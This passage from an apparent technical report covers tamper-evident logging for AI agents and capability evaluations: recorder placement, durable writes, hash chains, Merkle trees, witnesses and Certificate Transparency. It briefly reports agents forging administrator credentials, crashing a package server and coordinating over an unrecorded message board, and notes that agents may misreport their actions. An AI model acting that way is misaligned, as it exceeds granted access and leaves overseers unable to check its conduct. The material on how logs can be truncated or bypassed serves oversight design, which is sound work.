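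Both cases suggest that the log should treat the score as a value calculated from other entries. A result entry should give the outcome of every task and flag suspected cheating without deciding how to count it. The scoring rule and the harness should have their own entries, dated before the first run. An outsider could then recalculate the score under another rule and check whether the developer chose its rule before seeing the results.

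### Five runs and one published score

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new model can break into protected computers. It plans five runs of the same 20 tasks. Under its rules, the model crosses the threshold if it solves at least 30% of the tasks across all five runs, and any task left unfinished in an aborted run counts as a failure. The log might look like this:

| Entries | Event | Contents |
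|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluation planned | Model version, harness, five runs, scoring rule, 30% threshold, decision due by 10 March |
| 2–3 | Run 1 started; result | 7 of 20 solved |
| 4–5 | Run 2 started; result | 8 of 20 solved |
| 6–7 | Run 3 started; aborted | 6 solved after 12 tasks; duty engineer gives "network fault" as the reason |
| 8–9 | Run 4 started; result | 4 of 20 solved |
| 10–11 | Run 5 started; result | 9 of 20 solved |
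| 12 | Threshold judged not crossed | Head of evaluations; cites entry 9 only |
| 13 | Release approved | Chief executive; cites entry 12 |

The laboratory then announces that its model solved 20% of the tasks, safely below the threshold, but that figure comes from run 4 alone. Across all five runs the model solved 34 of 100, so it crossed the threshold under the laboratory's own rule.

Entry 1 is the most useful for exposing the selection, because it records the plan to do five runs and count them all. The result entries give the correct figure. Entry 12 shows where the selection happened and who was responsible, because in it the head of evaluations cited one of the four results and left out the aborted run. None of this proves dishonesty. Run 3 may have had a network fault, and she may have had a reason to distrust the other runs. But she would have to give that reason to someone who could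 see the results she didn't cite.

If the laboratory had logged only run 4, entry 1 would still have shown that four runs were missing. Without entry 1, the same log would have looked like an honest record of a single test. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for a similar reason. The laboratory has to give the plan, or at least a hash of it, to someone outside its control before the first run. Otherwise it could write a plan that suits the results afterwards and backdate it. It can still keep the tasks secret.

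A developer that runs an evaluation several times can publish only the most reassuring result. If a model reaches the threshold in two runs out of three on average, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five runs falls short is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. The developer could therefore usually report a result below the threshold.

Registration has limits. A laboratory could rehearse the test without logging it, find settings under which the model does badly, and only then register a plan with those settings. It could also openly register a weak test, which the log would record accurately. Catching unlogged rehearsals requires a recorder that the evaluation team cannot bypass, and someone who understands the test must judge its quality.

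Researchers may also object that they run informal tests all the time and can't write a plan for each one. A reasonable compromise would be to start an entry automatically for every run and let researchers label a run "exploratory" before it begins. They could not cite an exploratory run as evidence that a model is safe. An alarming result should still count as evidence of risk, because a developer has little reason to select runs that make its model look dangerous.

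### Full content or metadata

Each entry can contain the full text of the model's inputs and outputs, or only metadata (who did what, when, and a hash of the text). Sharif's format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and lets the organisation decide whether to store them elsewhere. Ojewale and colleagues also favour metadata, with pointers to fuller records kept under stricter access controls. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete inputs and outputs by default, at least for an initial period.

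Saving storage is a fairly weak reason to record only metadata. Sharif estimates that a busy agent producing 10,000 records a day would need 10 to 20 megabytes. If those records represent 5,000 tool calls and their responses, and each pair adds 4,000 tokens of new text at about four bytes per token, the full text would take up about 80 megabytes a day. Saving the model's entire input at every call would take much more space, because most of that input repeats what came before. At an average of 100,000 tokens per input, the total would reach 2 gigabytes a day.

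| What the log stores for one busy agent | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata and hashes (Sharif's estimate) | 10–20 MB | 3.6–7.2 GB |
| Full content, new text only | About 80 MB | About 29 GB |
| Full content, whole input at every call | About 2 GB | About 730 GB |

The last two rows are rough estimates and leave out images, which could easily take up more space than the text for an agent that works through screenshots. Even so, 1,200 such agents, roughly the number that used the message board in July, would produce about 96 gigabytes of new text a day. Storing it is unlikely to be a large expense for a company that can afford to run them. If the software saves only the new text, it must also record every point at which an agent's context was shortened or reset. Otherwise nobody could reconstruct what was in the model's context at a given moment.

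Keeping transcripts creates privacy and security risks. Transcripts from a product may contain customers' medical or financial details, and those from a hacking test may contain working attacks. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Ezell and colleagues suggest similar retention periods, with longer ones for riskier uses and an extension whenever an incident needs investigation.

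Capability evaluations rarely involve customers, so privacy is a much weaker reason not to store them in full. Developers should keep the full content of those evaluations and of any safety incident in a separate, restricted store, and put hashes of that content in the audit log. A hash cannot replace a deleted transcript, so developers have to maintain the restricted store for as long as anyone might need to ask questions, and at least as long as the law requires. For everyday use of a product, keeping metadata and storing the full content for a short period seems a fair compromise.

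## Capturing events completely and out of the recorded system's reach

Hashes and signatures cover only what a recorder has written, so omitting events at capture is a harder problem than later tampering. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording groups of AI agents, therefore rejects the idea of securing the storage while trusting whatever writes to it.

A log can omit an action or record it in too little detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) measures these problems separately. "Action coverage" is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and "record fidelity" is whether each entry has enough detail for someone to reconstruct the action. If a log records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, it scores well on coverage and badly on fidelity. An investigator who suspects the agent of copying private data would learn very little from the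 log.

### Where to record

When an agent acts, the model writes a request, the harness passes it to a tool, and the tool changes a file or contacts another computer. A developer can place a recorder at any of these points.

| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses | Who could silence or falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | The agent's account of its plans and actions | Anything the agent leaves out | The agent |
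| The harness | Model replies, tool calls, outputs and errors | Replies it discards; side effects that a tool doesn't report | Whoever controls the harness, including an agent that can write to its files |
| A relay between harness and model | Every request to the model and every reply | Whether the tools did what the harness reported | The relay's operator |
| The machine that hosts the sandbox | Programs started, files changed, containers reset | The agent's reasons; activity on other machines | The host's administrators |
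| The network boundary | Destinations, times and amounts of data, and sometimes the contents | Everything inside the sandbox; traffic that takes another route | The network's administrators |
| A separate machine that receives the request | What arrived and what it changed | Attempts that never arrived | That machine's operator |

Dai and colleagues built the relay because a harness cannot run an agent without calling the model. Their relay writes its own hash-chained log, stores it outside the harness, and has a public service timestamp the latest row. A program then compares the relay's log with the harness's record to find text that the harness omitted, which appears only in the relay's log, and text that it invented or rewrote, which appears only in the harness's record. According to Zhao, this comparison caught all 28 false records that had passed the harness's own hash-chain check.

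The comparison needs 15 to 26 lines of code for each record format, plus a short list of exemptions for text the harness legitimately writes itself, such as error messages. It doesn't need a careful reader. But the relay's log shows only that the model produced a sentence, not that it is true. For example, an agent may report that it deleted a file when the file is still there.

*HANSARD* proposes recording events at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to an agent's memory, and task handoffs between agents. An agent that avoided all five could do hardly anything, but the design still misses any channel without a recorder. For example, a recorder attached only to an official message system would have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised in July.

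If a laboratory can run only two recorders besides the harness's own, the best places for them are probably the relay and the network boundary. The relay recorder captures the agent's reasoning, the network recorder captures its contact with the outside world, and neither depends on the harness. A laboratory whose containers reset often, as OpenAI's did in July, would also want a recorder on the host.

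### Separate credentials and one-way writing

The recorder needs its own account and signing key, and the agent's account should have no rights over the log. Otherwise, whoever controls the agent's account could tamper with the recorder. The engineers who run the evaluation should not administer the log's storage either, because they could then tamper with the log.

The recorder should also have narrow permissions. Under one-way writing, it may add entries but not read, overwrite or delete them, and auditors use a separate, read-only account. Someone who took over the recorder could then add false entries or stop adding true ones, but could not remove existing entries. Some high-security sites enforce this with a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction.

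*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* tests a system with four roles. A planner drafts an action, a gate allows or refuses it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the log. The agent cannot write to the gate, its rules, the log or the auditor. It also cannot write to the stored hashes of the gate's code and rules, which would reveal a later change to either. The executor itself records each approval as used, because a separate clean-up step could fail unnoticed and leave the approval usable again.

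### When an event counts as recorded

Between an event and a safe entry there are four steps:

1. The recorder receives the event and holds it in its own memory.
2. The recorder writes the entry to a file, but the operating system usually keeps the new data in memory for a while.
3. The operating system forces the data onto the disk, a step known as synchronisation or flushing.
4. The recorder acknowledges the entry, which tells the waiting program that it can go on.

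If the recorder crashes after step 1, the entry is lost. After step 2, the entry will normally survive a recorder crash but not a power cut. It is durable only after step 3, and only if the disk has actually stored what it reports as stored. Many systems send the acknowledgement early to run faster. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, points out that these systems cannot guarantee that the entry will survive an immediate crash, however good their cryptography.

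If 1,200 agents each act every 2.4 seconds, their log receives roughly 500 events a second. If the log flushes once a second, a power cut just before a flush loses 500 entries, and one at a random moment loses 250 on average. Flushing every 20 milliseconds would reduce the maximum loss to 10. Even a small loss can matter, because the missing entries are always the last ones before the crash, and the agents may have caused it. For example, the final second of entries would have been valuable when OpenAI's agents brought down the package server on 4 July.

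### The cost of durable entries

Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, checks each request to a model against a policy, writes the decision to a log, and returns a signed receipt. The receipt records whether the entry is durable, which distinguishes a safe acknowledgement from an early one. The operator chooses either a buffered mode, which doesn't wait for the disk, or one of two synchronised modes, which do. "Data sync" forces the log file's contents to disk, and "full sync" forces its metadata too.

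Beshane measured the modes on one Apple M4 Pro computer. The figures below are for four parallel workers and 2,048-byte prompts, with 20 repetitions of 1,000 requests each.

| Mode | What the receipt states | Median time | 99th percentile | Requests a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | No receipt | 0.001 ms | 0.003 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered | Not durable | 0.14 ms | 0.24 ms | 27,193 |
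| Data sync | Durable | 16.0 ms | 34.0 ms | 240 |
| Full sync | Durable | 16.0 ms | 29.7 ms | 244 |

Durable writes made each request about 113 times slower. Adding workers did not help, because the prototype writes one entry at a time to keep them in order. Throughput stayed at about 243 durable entries a second, while the median wait rose from 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 milliseconds with eight. At 500 events a second, the prototype would fall behind by more than 250 entries every second.

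Databases commonly work around this by flushing entries in groups, which Beshane didn't test. A recorder that collected entries for 20 milliseconds and flushed ten together would need only 50 flushes a second, and it could still wait for each flush to finish before acknowledging the entries in it.

If a write fails, the prototype stops accepting requests, because continuing would leave a gap in the log that would later need explaining. When it restarts, it discards a half-written final entry but will not open the log if a complete entry is damaged or an entry number is missing. Opening, checking and sorting 100,000 entries took just under a second.

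RuntimeGuard-AI also has large gaps. It doesn't verify the caller's claims about which model ran, who the user was or what time it was, and a program that bypasses the policy check leaves no entry. It can't detect when someone replaces the whole log with an older valid copy. The measurements are Beshane's own and come from a single machine. An earlier paper on RuntimeGuard-AI claimed performance that the released prototype did not reproduce. Beshane acknowledges this and rebuilt the system around claims that others could test.

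*Separation of Duties* found that a log can also lose entries when several processes write to it at once. The three fullest versions of its system recorded every stage of every action in the main benchmark, which ran 313 cases one after another. But with simultaneous writers, silent losses grew with the number of writers, reaching 21.93% with four and nearly a third with eight. The system also left 12 torn lines, which mix or cut off entries. A log can therefore pass a completeness test and still lose records under a busier workload.

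The repair let only one process write at a time, wrote each entry in a single operation, and flushed it to disk before continuing. Losses then fell to zero in all five repetitions with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the log had also been skipping malformed lines without warning, so the system needed a separate check to count them.

Reading also became slow, which matters because the system has to look up past approvals before it acts. With 50,000 lines in the log, finding a recent entry took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Searching backwards from the end cut these times to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. A system that makes a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 lines within a month or two. All these measurements come from one Windows laptop, so the percentages will differ elsewhere, but the underlying fault,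 several programs writing to one file without taking turns, is common.

### Blocking an action until its entry is safe

A developer can make the agent wait for a durable entry before it acts, or let it act and log the event afterwards. Waiting guarantees that every action that passes through the recorder has been recorded, even if the machine fails a moment later. A 16-millisecond wait hardly matters for a single agent, because the model usually takes far longer to write its next request. But if 1,200 agents shared one log at Beshane's speed, each could make only one durable entry every five seconds, which is probably too slow without grouping entries.

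The stronger objection is that blocking turns a fault in the log into a fault in the whole system. A full disk, for example, would stop every agent. A hospital that relies on an AI assistant might reasonably reject that risk. The objection is weaker for tests of dangerous capabilities, because nobody is waiting for the service and a laboratory that can't record such a test should not run it.

For ordinary products, a sensible compromise is to require a log entry before any action that is hard to reverse, such as sending an email, changing permissions or spending money, and to log other actions afterwards. Threshold decisions and release approvals should always wait for their log entries, since people already take hours or days to make them.

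Even with blocking, the machine can fail between the entry and the action, so the log may contain an action that never happened. Sharif's paired entries for permission and result help because an investigator can look for permissions with no result.

### Sequence numbers, heartbeats and matched outcomes

If every event gets the next number in a series, a jump from 41 to 43 shows that one is missing. A log that numbers entries as they arrive will produce an unbroken series even if half the events were lost on the way, so the recorder should number each event where it happens. *HANSARD* does this separately for each channel, which also shows the reader where the gap is. Sequence numbers can't expose an event that never received a number. They also can't expose entries missing from the end of the series, because no later number follows them.

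Heartbeats reveal when entries are missing from the end of a log. A heartbeat is an entry that the recorder sends at fixed intervals whether or not anything has happened, for example "running, last event 4,812" every ten seconds. If the heartbeats stop at 14:05, the reader knows that later events may have gone unrecorded. If a heartbeat reports event 4,812 but the log ends at 4,790, then 22 entries are missing. But a working recorder will keep sending heartbeats even if it is disconnected from the system it is meant to record.

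A third check requires every request to have exactly one recorded outcome: completed, refused, failed or timed out. If a request has no outcome, an entry is missing or the work is still going on; if it has two, something ran twice or one entry is wrong. Retries need care, because a program that gets no answer will often send the same request again. Beshane's prototype recognises the repeat and returns the original decision without writing a second entry.

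The rule fails when the request and the outcome are both missing, as with the tool calls that SWE-agent dropped. The same happens with a discarded evaluation run if the evaluation software records both the start and the result. The scheduler, the program that assigns computers to jobs, would be a better source for the start record, since a laboratory can't easily run a large model without it. An auditor could then ask for the outcome of every job the scheduler started.

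### Receipts held by the other party

An agent's actions often reach systems that keep their own records, which an auditor can compare with the agent's log. In a teaching case that Zhao constructed, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments to outside recipients, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao reaches no verdict on that email and suggests that the gateway should record which program sent each message.

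*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) turned this kind of comparison into a protocol for networks whose computers belong to different organisations. Before sending a message, a computer enters it in its own log and attaches a signed statement of the log's newest hash. The receiver checks the signature, logs the message and sends back a signed statement of its own log's newest hash. Each computer then has proof that the other logged the exchange, and passes that proof to the other's witnesses, the computers assigned to check on it.

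From time to time a witness asks the computer for all its entries between two of these signed statements. If the entries don't reproduce the signed hashes, the witness has proof of tampering and the computer is "exposed". If the computer doesn't answer, it is only "suspected", because the network may be slow, and a later answer removes the suspicion.

PeerReview doesn't reveal a message between two computers if both hide it, which is a serious weakness when one company owns both computers. PeerReview also can't check whether a computer's reports about the outside world are true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale.

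The guarantee also requires each computer to be honest or have at least one honest witness. If the system must catch every fault, its message traffic grows with the square of the number of computers, which limits it to some hundreds of computers. The traffic grows much more slowly if users accept a small chance of missing a fault. *TNIC* (2025) describes a version that needs fewer messages because a trusted network card certifies each one.

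PeerReview's witnesses also replay the log on a correct copy of the software to see whether it behaves the same way. This works only if the same inputs always give the same outputs, which is rarely true of AI models on shared servers. Du and Chen got exact replays only by fixing the model and its settings and running one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. Developers of AI logs can therefore adopt PeerReview's receipts more easily than its replays.

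Du and Chen's system, Audita, combines receipts with the citations in each message. If a message is absent but another message cites it or a receipt mentions it, Audita lists it as missing and identifies its author. It flagged every deletion in 450 simulated tests. The records are small, at 393 bytes per signed message.

Audita's guarantee starts only when it seals a batch of messages by publishing a signed hash that covers them all. Before that, a compromised recorder could drop a message. Du and Chen rely on short batches and several copies of the recorder to limit the damage.

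Receipts can also go missing. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's request issues the receipt and sends it to a log, where the agent's owner can look it up. The owner can verify each receipt but can't tell whether the log's operator has returned all of them. One remedy is to send every receipt to several independent logs, so that an operator could hide a receipt only by colluding with all the others.

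None of this helps with a channel that issues no receipts. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between their simulated agents off the recorded channel, Audita could not detect about 0.16 of the responsibility for the outcome, although it did not wrongly assign responsibility to any agent as a result. In July, some of the agents' messages went through outside services, and only those services could have supplied a second record.

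## Making alteration detectable, including by the log's keeper

A log that captures every event is still weak evidence if its keeper can rewrite it afterwards. The methods for detecting a rewrite are decades old, and designers of logs for AI agents mostly reuse them. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agent runs, treats its signing methods as established and traces hash linking to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents.

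### A chain of four entries

In 1991 Haber and Stornetta proposed linking each record to the one before it with a hash. If eᵢ is entry number i and H is the hash function, the log stores with each entry the value

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where ‖ means "joined to" and h₀ is a fixed starting value, such as zero. Each hash therefore depends on its own entry and on every earlier one.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so suppose a log uses a toy rule: multiply the previous hash by 31, add 17 times the entry, and keep the last three digits. A laboratory logs how many of 20 hacking tasks its model solved in each of four runs. Someone later changes the second result from 8 to 5.

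| Entry | Original result | Original hash | Result after the edit | Hash that now fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 119 | 7 | 119 |
| 2 | 8 | 825 | 5 | 774 |
| 3 | 4 | 643 | 4 | 062 |
| 4 | 9 | 086 | 9 | 075 |

If the editor changes only the result, the log still has 825 beside entry 2, but a reader who repeats the calculation gets 774. Replacing 825 with 774 moves the mismatch to entry 3, because 774 and a result of 4 give 062, while the log has 643. The editor has to replace every later hash as well. With the toy rule, the editor could instead look for a false result that gives the same hash, but nobody can feasibly do this with SHA-256, a standard hash function.

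The last entry in a hash chain has less protection because no later entry depends on it. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested edits at ten places in a log of 10,000 events, and the hash chain revealed all except the edit to the final event. Deletions gave the same result.

### Rewriting the whole chain

A keeper with the only copy can replace all the later hashes in moments. If the laboratory stores 774, 062 and 075 in place of the old values, a reader who checks every link will find nothing wrong, and no trace of the 8 remains. If the laboratory holds the signing key, it can sign the new entries too. Only someone who had written down the old final hash, 086, could tell that the log had changed. The final hash, usually signed and given with the number of entries, is called the log head.

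Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes Brian Kuan's open-source package of the same name, which writes a hash-chained record of an agent's tool calls, model calls and approvals. Anyone can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission, but a vendor that holds the only copy can delete a day of embarrassing records and recompute the rest of the chain. Kuan recommends having a witness outside the vendor's control periodically store the number of records and the latest hash. He has an interest in recommending this because he plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, but he is right about the weakness.

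### Merkle trees

To check an entry against the head of a chain, a reader needs the data for every later link. For a log of 80 million events, that might mean 800 megabytes to prove that it contains one randomly chosen event, according to Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They instead used a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. With eight entries, it looks like this:

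```
                   h1-8
             /              \
         h1-4                h5-8
        /    \              /    \
     h1-2    h3-4        h5-6    h7-8
     /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4      h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of entry 3, h3-4 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined together, and so on up to h1-8, the root. The keeper signs the root and the number of entries, which together form the log head.

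Suppose an inspector has the head and a copy of entry 3, and wants proof that the entry is in the log. The keeper supplies three hashes, h4, h1-2 and h5-8, which form an inclusion proof. The inspector then:

1. hashes entry 3 to get h3
2. joins h3 to h4 and hashes them to get h3-4
3. joins h1-2 to h3-4 and hashes them to get h1-4
4. joins h1-4 to h5-8, hashes them, and compares the result with the root in the head.

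If anyone had altered entry 3, the result would not match. The inspector never sees the other seven entries.

Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 8 (2³) entries needs three hashes, and a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the longer proof is 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach got a 3-kilobyte proof for their log of 80 million events. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 with the signing done elsewhere. The tree is therefore unlikely to slow down a log that receives 500 events a second, the rate estimated earlier for 1,200 busy agents.

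Real systems also mark which hashes come from entries and which come from pairs of hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies adding a 0 byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a 1 byte in front of a pair. Without these prefixes, a dishonest keeper could present two joined hashes as an entry.

### Proving that a newer log extends an older one

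An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log with a given head, but the keeper could later issue a new head for a log with a different history. A consistency proof rules this out by showing that the new log begins with all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order.

Suppose the inspector stored the root when the log had four entries, so the stored value is h1-4. The log now has eight entries, and the keeper supplies h5-8. The inspector hashes h1-4 and h5-8 together and compares the result with the new root. If the keeper had changed entry 2 in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different h1-4, and the keeper could not feasibly find a false h5-8 that made the result match.

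The proof needs more hashes when the old log's entries don't exactly fill one branch of the new tree. Laurie and colleagues give the example of a log that grows from three entries to seven. The keeper supplies h1-2, h3, h4 and h5-7. The inspector rebuilds the old root from h1-2 and h3, which shows that the old log contained these hashes, and then rebuilds the new root from all four. For a log of n entries, the proof has at most log₂ n + 1 hashes, with the logarithm rounded up. For 1,048,576 entries, that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

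These proofs expose tampering only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that a keeper who knows nobody will check a particular head can tamper with whatever that head covers. By their definition, a log that nobody audits isn't tamper-evident, even if it uses a Merkle tree. Each auditor can skip some heads, as long as every head is checked by at least one auditor.

### Protecting old entries after a break-in

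An intruder who takes over the recorder also gets its secret key, and could use it to authenticate altered versions of old entries. In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a recorder that changes its key after every entry. It starts with a secret key, A₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For entry j, the recorder:

1. adds the entry to the hash chain
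2. uses the current key, Aⱼ, to compute an authentication code for the latest hash, which nobody can produce without the key
3. computes the next key by hashing the current one with a fixed label: Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aⱼ)
4. permanently erases Aⱼ.

An intruder who arrives after the recorder has finished entry 100 will find only the key for entry 101. Nobody can feasibly run the hash backwards, so the intruder can delete the old entries but not write convincing replacements. The trusted machine can compute every key from A₀ and will detect the damage when it next checks the log. If the intruder arrives before the recorder erases the key for entry 100, that entry is also at risk.

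This property is called forward security. Bellare and Yee (2001; first version 1998) formally defined it, gave proofs for it, and applied it to access logs.

Forward-secure keys could have helped on July 13, when OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials for the package server. If the server had kept a log protected by these keys, investigators could have checked whether anyone had changed entries made before the forgery, though they could not have trusted later ones. Schneier and Kelsey add that a machine with a fast, reliable connection should simply send each entry elsewhere at once. Most AI laboratories have such connections, so forward-secure keys seem most useful for tests on isolated networks and during outages.

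The method does little against a dishonest keeper. A developer that generated A₀ could keep a copy, recompute all the keys and rewrite the log from the beginning. Even if the developer erased its copy, whoever runs the trusted machine could forge entries. Crosby and Wallach therefore treat forward security as a defence for cases where the keeper is honest until a break-in. Their own design assumes that the keeper may be dishonest from the start.

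### Truncation and split views

A keeper can also cheat without editing an entry. One way is truncation, which means cutting entries off the end of the log. If the laboratory deletes its fourth run, the other three still form a valid chain ending in 643. Another is a split view, in which the keeper maintains two versions of the log. It might show a regulator the version with 8 in entry 2 and investors the version with 5. Each version passes every check a reader can make alone. In *Agent Flight Recorder*'s tests, neither the chain nor the Merkle tree revealed any of the ten forks, which are logs that split into two versions partway through.

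A witness can expose both tricks by storing log heads. At regular intervals:

1. The keeper signs a new head and sends it to the witness, with a consistency proof from the last head the witness accepted.
2. The witness checks the proof against its own stored copy of that head.
3. If the proof is valid, the witness countersigns the new head and stores it.
4. Readers accept only a head that the witness has countersigned.

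If the keeper deletes entry 4 after the witness has stored a head for four entries, the keeper can't prove that a log of three entries extends that head. The keeper also can't get countersignatures for two conflicting versions unless the witness colludes. A reader who worries that a countersigned head is out of date can ask the witness for the latest one.

A log can use several witnesses so that readers don't have to trust just one. Suppose there are five, and readers accept a head countersigned by any three. To get two conflicting versions accepted, the keeper would need six countersignatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If readers accepted only two countersignatures, the keeper could show each version to a different pair, and no witness would notice. Requiring four would mean that at least three witnesses had to cheat, but the keeper could not get a new head accepted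 whenever two witnesses were offline.

Schneier and Kelsey proposed an early form of witnessing, in which machines periodically record the latest hash from one another's logs in their own. A compromised machine then can't rewrite its earlier entries without creating a mismatch with the hashes stored on the others. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the people who submit events pass the log heads they receive to auditors, who compare them.

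These comparisons are harder to organise than to describe. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie and colleagues concede that a log can defeat their auditing by showing different clients different views, so readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party until some further mechanism compares those views. An earlier draft, *TRANS (Public Notary Transparency)*, had claimed that readers could efficiently detect such a split view by comparing roots and consistency proofs.

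Witnesses protect an entry only once they have stored a head that covers it. If the keeper sends a head every hour, it has up to an hour to change a new entry undetected.

### Witnesses, timestamp authorities and blockchains

Storing a log head with an outside party or system is often called anchoring. Besides countersigning witnesses, a keeper can use a timestamp authority, which signs a hash together with the time, or a public blockchain, a shared record maintained by many computers that no single owner controls.

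| | Countersigning witness | Timestamp authority | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low | Low | From cents to thousands of dollars, depending on the network and how often the keeper anchors |
| Delay | One exchange over the internet, so usually seconds at most | Also one exchange | Seconds to minutes, and longer if the network is congested |
| Whom readers must trust | The witness not to collude with the keeper | The authority to protect its key and report the right time | The network to keep running and not to reverse old records |
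| Truncation | Exposed if readers ask for the latest head | Exposed only if someone else has kept the later timestamp | Exposed if readers look up the latest head |
| Split views | Blocked if readers insist on the countersignature | Not blocked | Exposed if readers know which account to check |

The split-view row shows the main reason to prefer a witness to a timestamp authority. An authority does not need a log's history to issue a timestamp, so it will stamp the heads of two conflicting versions. Its timestamp does prevent anyone from backdating a document such as an evaluation plan. A log can use both, as *NovaFabric* does by combining timestamps with a Merkle log.

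*Agent Flight Recorder* argues that only a public blockchain lets strangers settle a dispute without first agreeing on a witness or an authority. The parties still need to know which blockchain account belongs to the keeper, since a dishonest keeper could anchor a second log under another account. They also need access to the entries, because the blockchain holds only hashes.

A developer and its regulator can agree on witnesses in advance, so the blockchain's advantage matters less to them. It would matter more if one company's agent damaged another company and the two companies had never dealt with each other. *Agent Flight Recorder* accepts that a timestamp authority or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have already chosen an auditor.

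### The measured cost of anchoring

The prototype that Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built for *Agent Flight Recorder* groups events into batches and builds a Merkle tree for each one. It hashes the tree's root with the previous batch's anchored hash, then anchors the result on a blockchain. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next anchored hash no longer matches the remaining records.

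In tests with a simulated agent, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The paper's summary presents the larger figures as overhead, but its detailed results show that they are totals. With batches of 100, about one event in a hundred took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the prototype also prepared a blockchain transaction. On 38 events from real coding agents, the full system added about 14 microseconds to the median.

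To estimate the cost of anchoring, Bindschaedler and colleagues ran 100 transactions on a test network and measured how much computation each used. They then applied assumed prices for Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and for a cheaper network built on it. The figures below are for 100,000 events arriving at one per second.

| Events per anchor | Longest time before an anchor | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
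|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Cost depends on the number of anchors, not the number of events. At the same prices, a laboratory that anchored one head an hour would pay about $60,000 a year on Ethereum or $20 on the cheaper network, however many agents it ran. The cheaper networks often rely on a single operator to order transactions, and an outage at that operator would delay anchors. The keeper could also delay them deliberately, so someone needs to watch for late anchors.

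Once the prototype anchored its batches, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork in the tests. This is some evidence that the code works but little evidence about real attacks, since the mathematics predicts the same result and the tests covered only ten positions in a single log. Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't build the alternatives, so there is no measured comparison with a witness or a timestamp authority.

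### Certificate Transparency

The largest example of a tamper-evident public log protects websites. A site proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a file signed by a company called a certificate authority. Any authority that browsers trust can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless or compromised authority endangers every site. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites that someone used to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar knew of the break-in for weeks before the public found out.

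Engineers at Google began work on Certificate Transparency that year, and the IETF published the first version in June 2013. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority usually sends a near-final version to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set time, typically 24 hours.
3. The authority includes these timestamps in the finished certificate.
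4. The browser rejects a certificate that doesn't come with enough of them.
5. Website owners, or services they hire, search the logs for certificates that they never requested.

Browser makers introduced the requirement gradually. Google's Chrome applied it to one premium class of certificate in 2015 and to all new certificates from April 2018. Apple's Safari has a similar rule, and Firefox began enforcing one on desktop in February 2025. Chrome and Safari require timestamps from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days, and from three for longer ones. An authority can still issue a certificate without logging it, but visitors to a site that uses it will see an error.

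Searching the logs has revealed misconduct that an authority's own review missed. In 2015 Google found a certificate for its own domain that it had never requested, issued by a subsidiary of Symantec, then a major authority. Symantec's first review found 23 improper certificates. Google then searched the logs and found more, and the total eventually reached 187 issued without the domain owners' knowledge. In response, Google made Chrome require logging for all new Symantec certificates from June 2016, almost two years before it required this of other authorities.

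The logs have also failed. Some have published inconsistent lists of the authorities whose certificates they accept. In 2021 a single flipped bit corrupted a log run by DigiCert, another authority, so that its entries no longer matched the head it had signed. The log could not recover, because issuing a corrected head would have looked the same as altering past entries. Certificates remain usable after such failures because they carry timestamps from more than one log, and browser makers can drop a bad log from their approved lists. A log for AI incidents needs the same redundancy, as well as an agreed way to close a damaged log and start another.

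Version 2.0 of the standard dates from 2021 and remains experimental. The industry has not adopted it, and the deployed system still uses the first version.

### Why the precedent transfers only in part

Certificates are public, so anyone can read the logs, and a website owner can easily recognise a false certificate. Google discovered Symantec's improper certificates because it could read the entries and knew which certificates it had requested. Many records of AI incidents, however, have to stay confidential. If a developer publishes only hashes of them, outsiders can check that the log is growing consistently, but they can't tell whether a result is false or an incident is missing.

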